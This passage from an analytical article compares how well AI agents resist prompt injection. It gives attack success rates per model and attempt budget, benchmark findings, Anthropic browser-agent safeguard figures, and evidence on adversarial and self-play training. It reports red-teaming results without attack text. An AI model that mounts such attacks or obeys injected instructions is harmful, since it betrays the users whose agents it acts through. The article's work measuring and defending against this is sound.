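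If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give attackers a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. They needed 200 to reach about that level, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others. KataGo's weaknesses were similarly concentrated. A developer who found the weak situations could remove much of the risk.

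The strongest result against the prediction from Go is that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the browser test. The Decoder describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software, so it may depend partly on safeguards around the model. The test also covered only 129 scenarios and one method of searching for attacks. If attacks actually succeeded in 2% of scenarios, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successes about 7% of the time.

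Attackers have continued to find weaknesses in newer models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark it knows of had beaten. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is exploitable.

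The best-defended agents are becoming harder to exploit with a small amount of search. Attackers needed about 31 attempts per success across the models in the public competition, and on Gray Swan's test, attackers given 15 attempts against Opus 5 now succeed in only 2% of cases. A small search still works against weaker models and on some attack surfaces, and low success rates add up when an agent reads thousands of documents.

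### Scale or targeted training?

The public competition gives little evidence that models become more robust simply by becoming more capable, which would let developers expect the problem to shrink without special effort. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in capability could account for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. With 13 models, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance.

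Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its robustness than its score was. Among models from the same company, capability may help. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of Anthropic's three models, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from adversarial training.

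Anthropic's figures for its browser agent separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards around it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
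| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

On its own, the newer Sonnet 4.5 was just as robust as Sonnet 4, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was slightly more robust than either. Attacks succeeded about two-fifths less often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5. The improved safeguards cut the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 to about a seventh, so work aimed at the problem helped much more than using a better general model.

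Wallace and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for targeted training. They trained copies of the same small defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could practise on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and became most robust against the self-play attacker. Greater general capability can't explain this difference. OpenAI also reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect its ordinary capabilities.

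It is less clear why Claude Opus 5 improved. Anthropic's system card reports that the model's largest gains over Opus 4.8 on agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. A gain concentrated in one area suggests targeted work, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

Scale still matters, because GPT-Red needed a strong starting model, a great deal of training compute and many queries to its defenders. Developers can make models more robust by using compute to find attacks and train against them. More capable models also help attackers, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 could already write attacks about as well as the people in the competition. Whether agents keep getting safer depends partly on whether developers can find and fix weaknesses faster than outsiders can use better models to find new ones.
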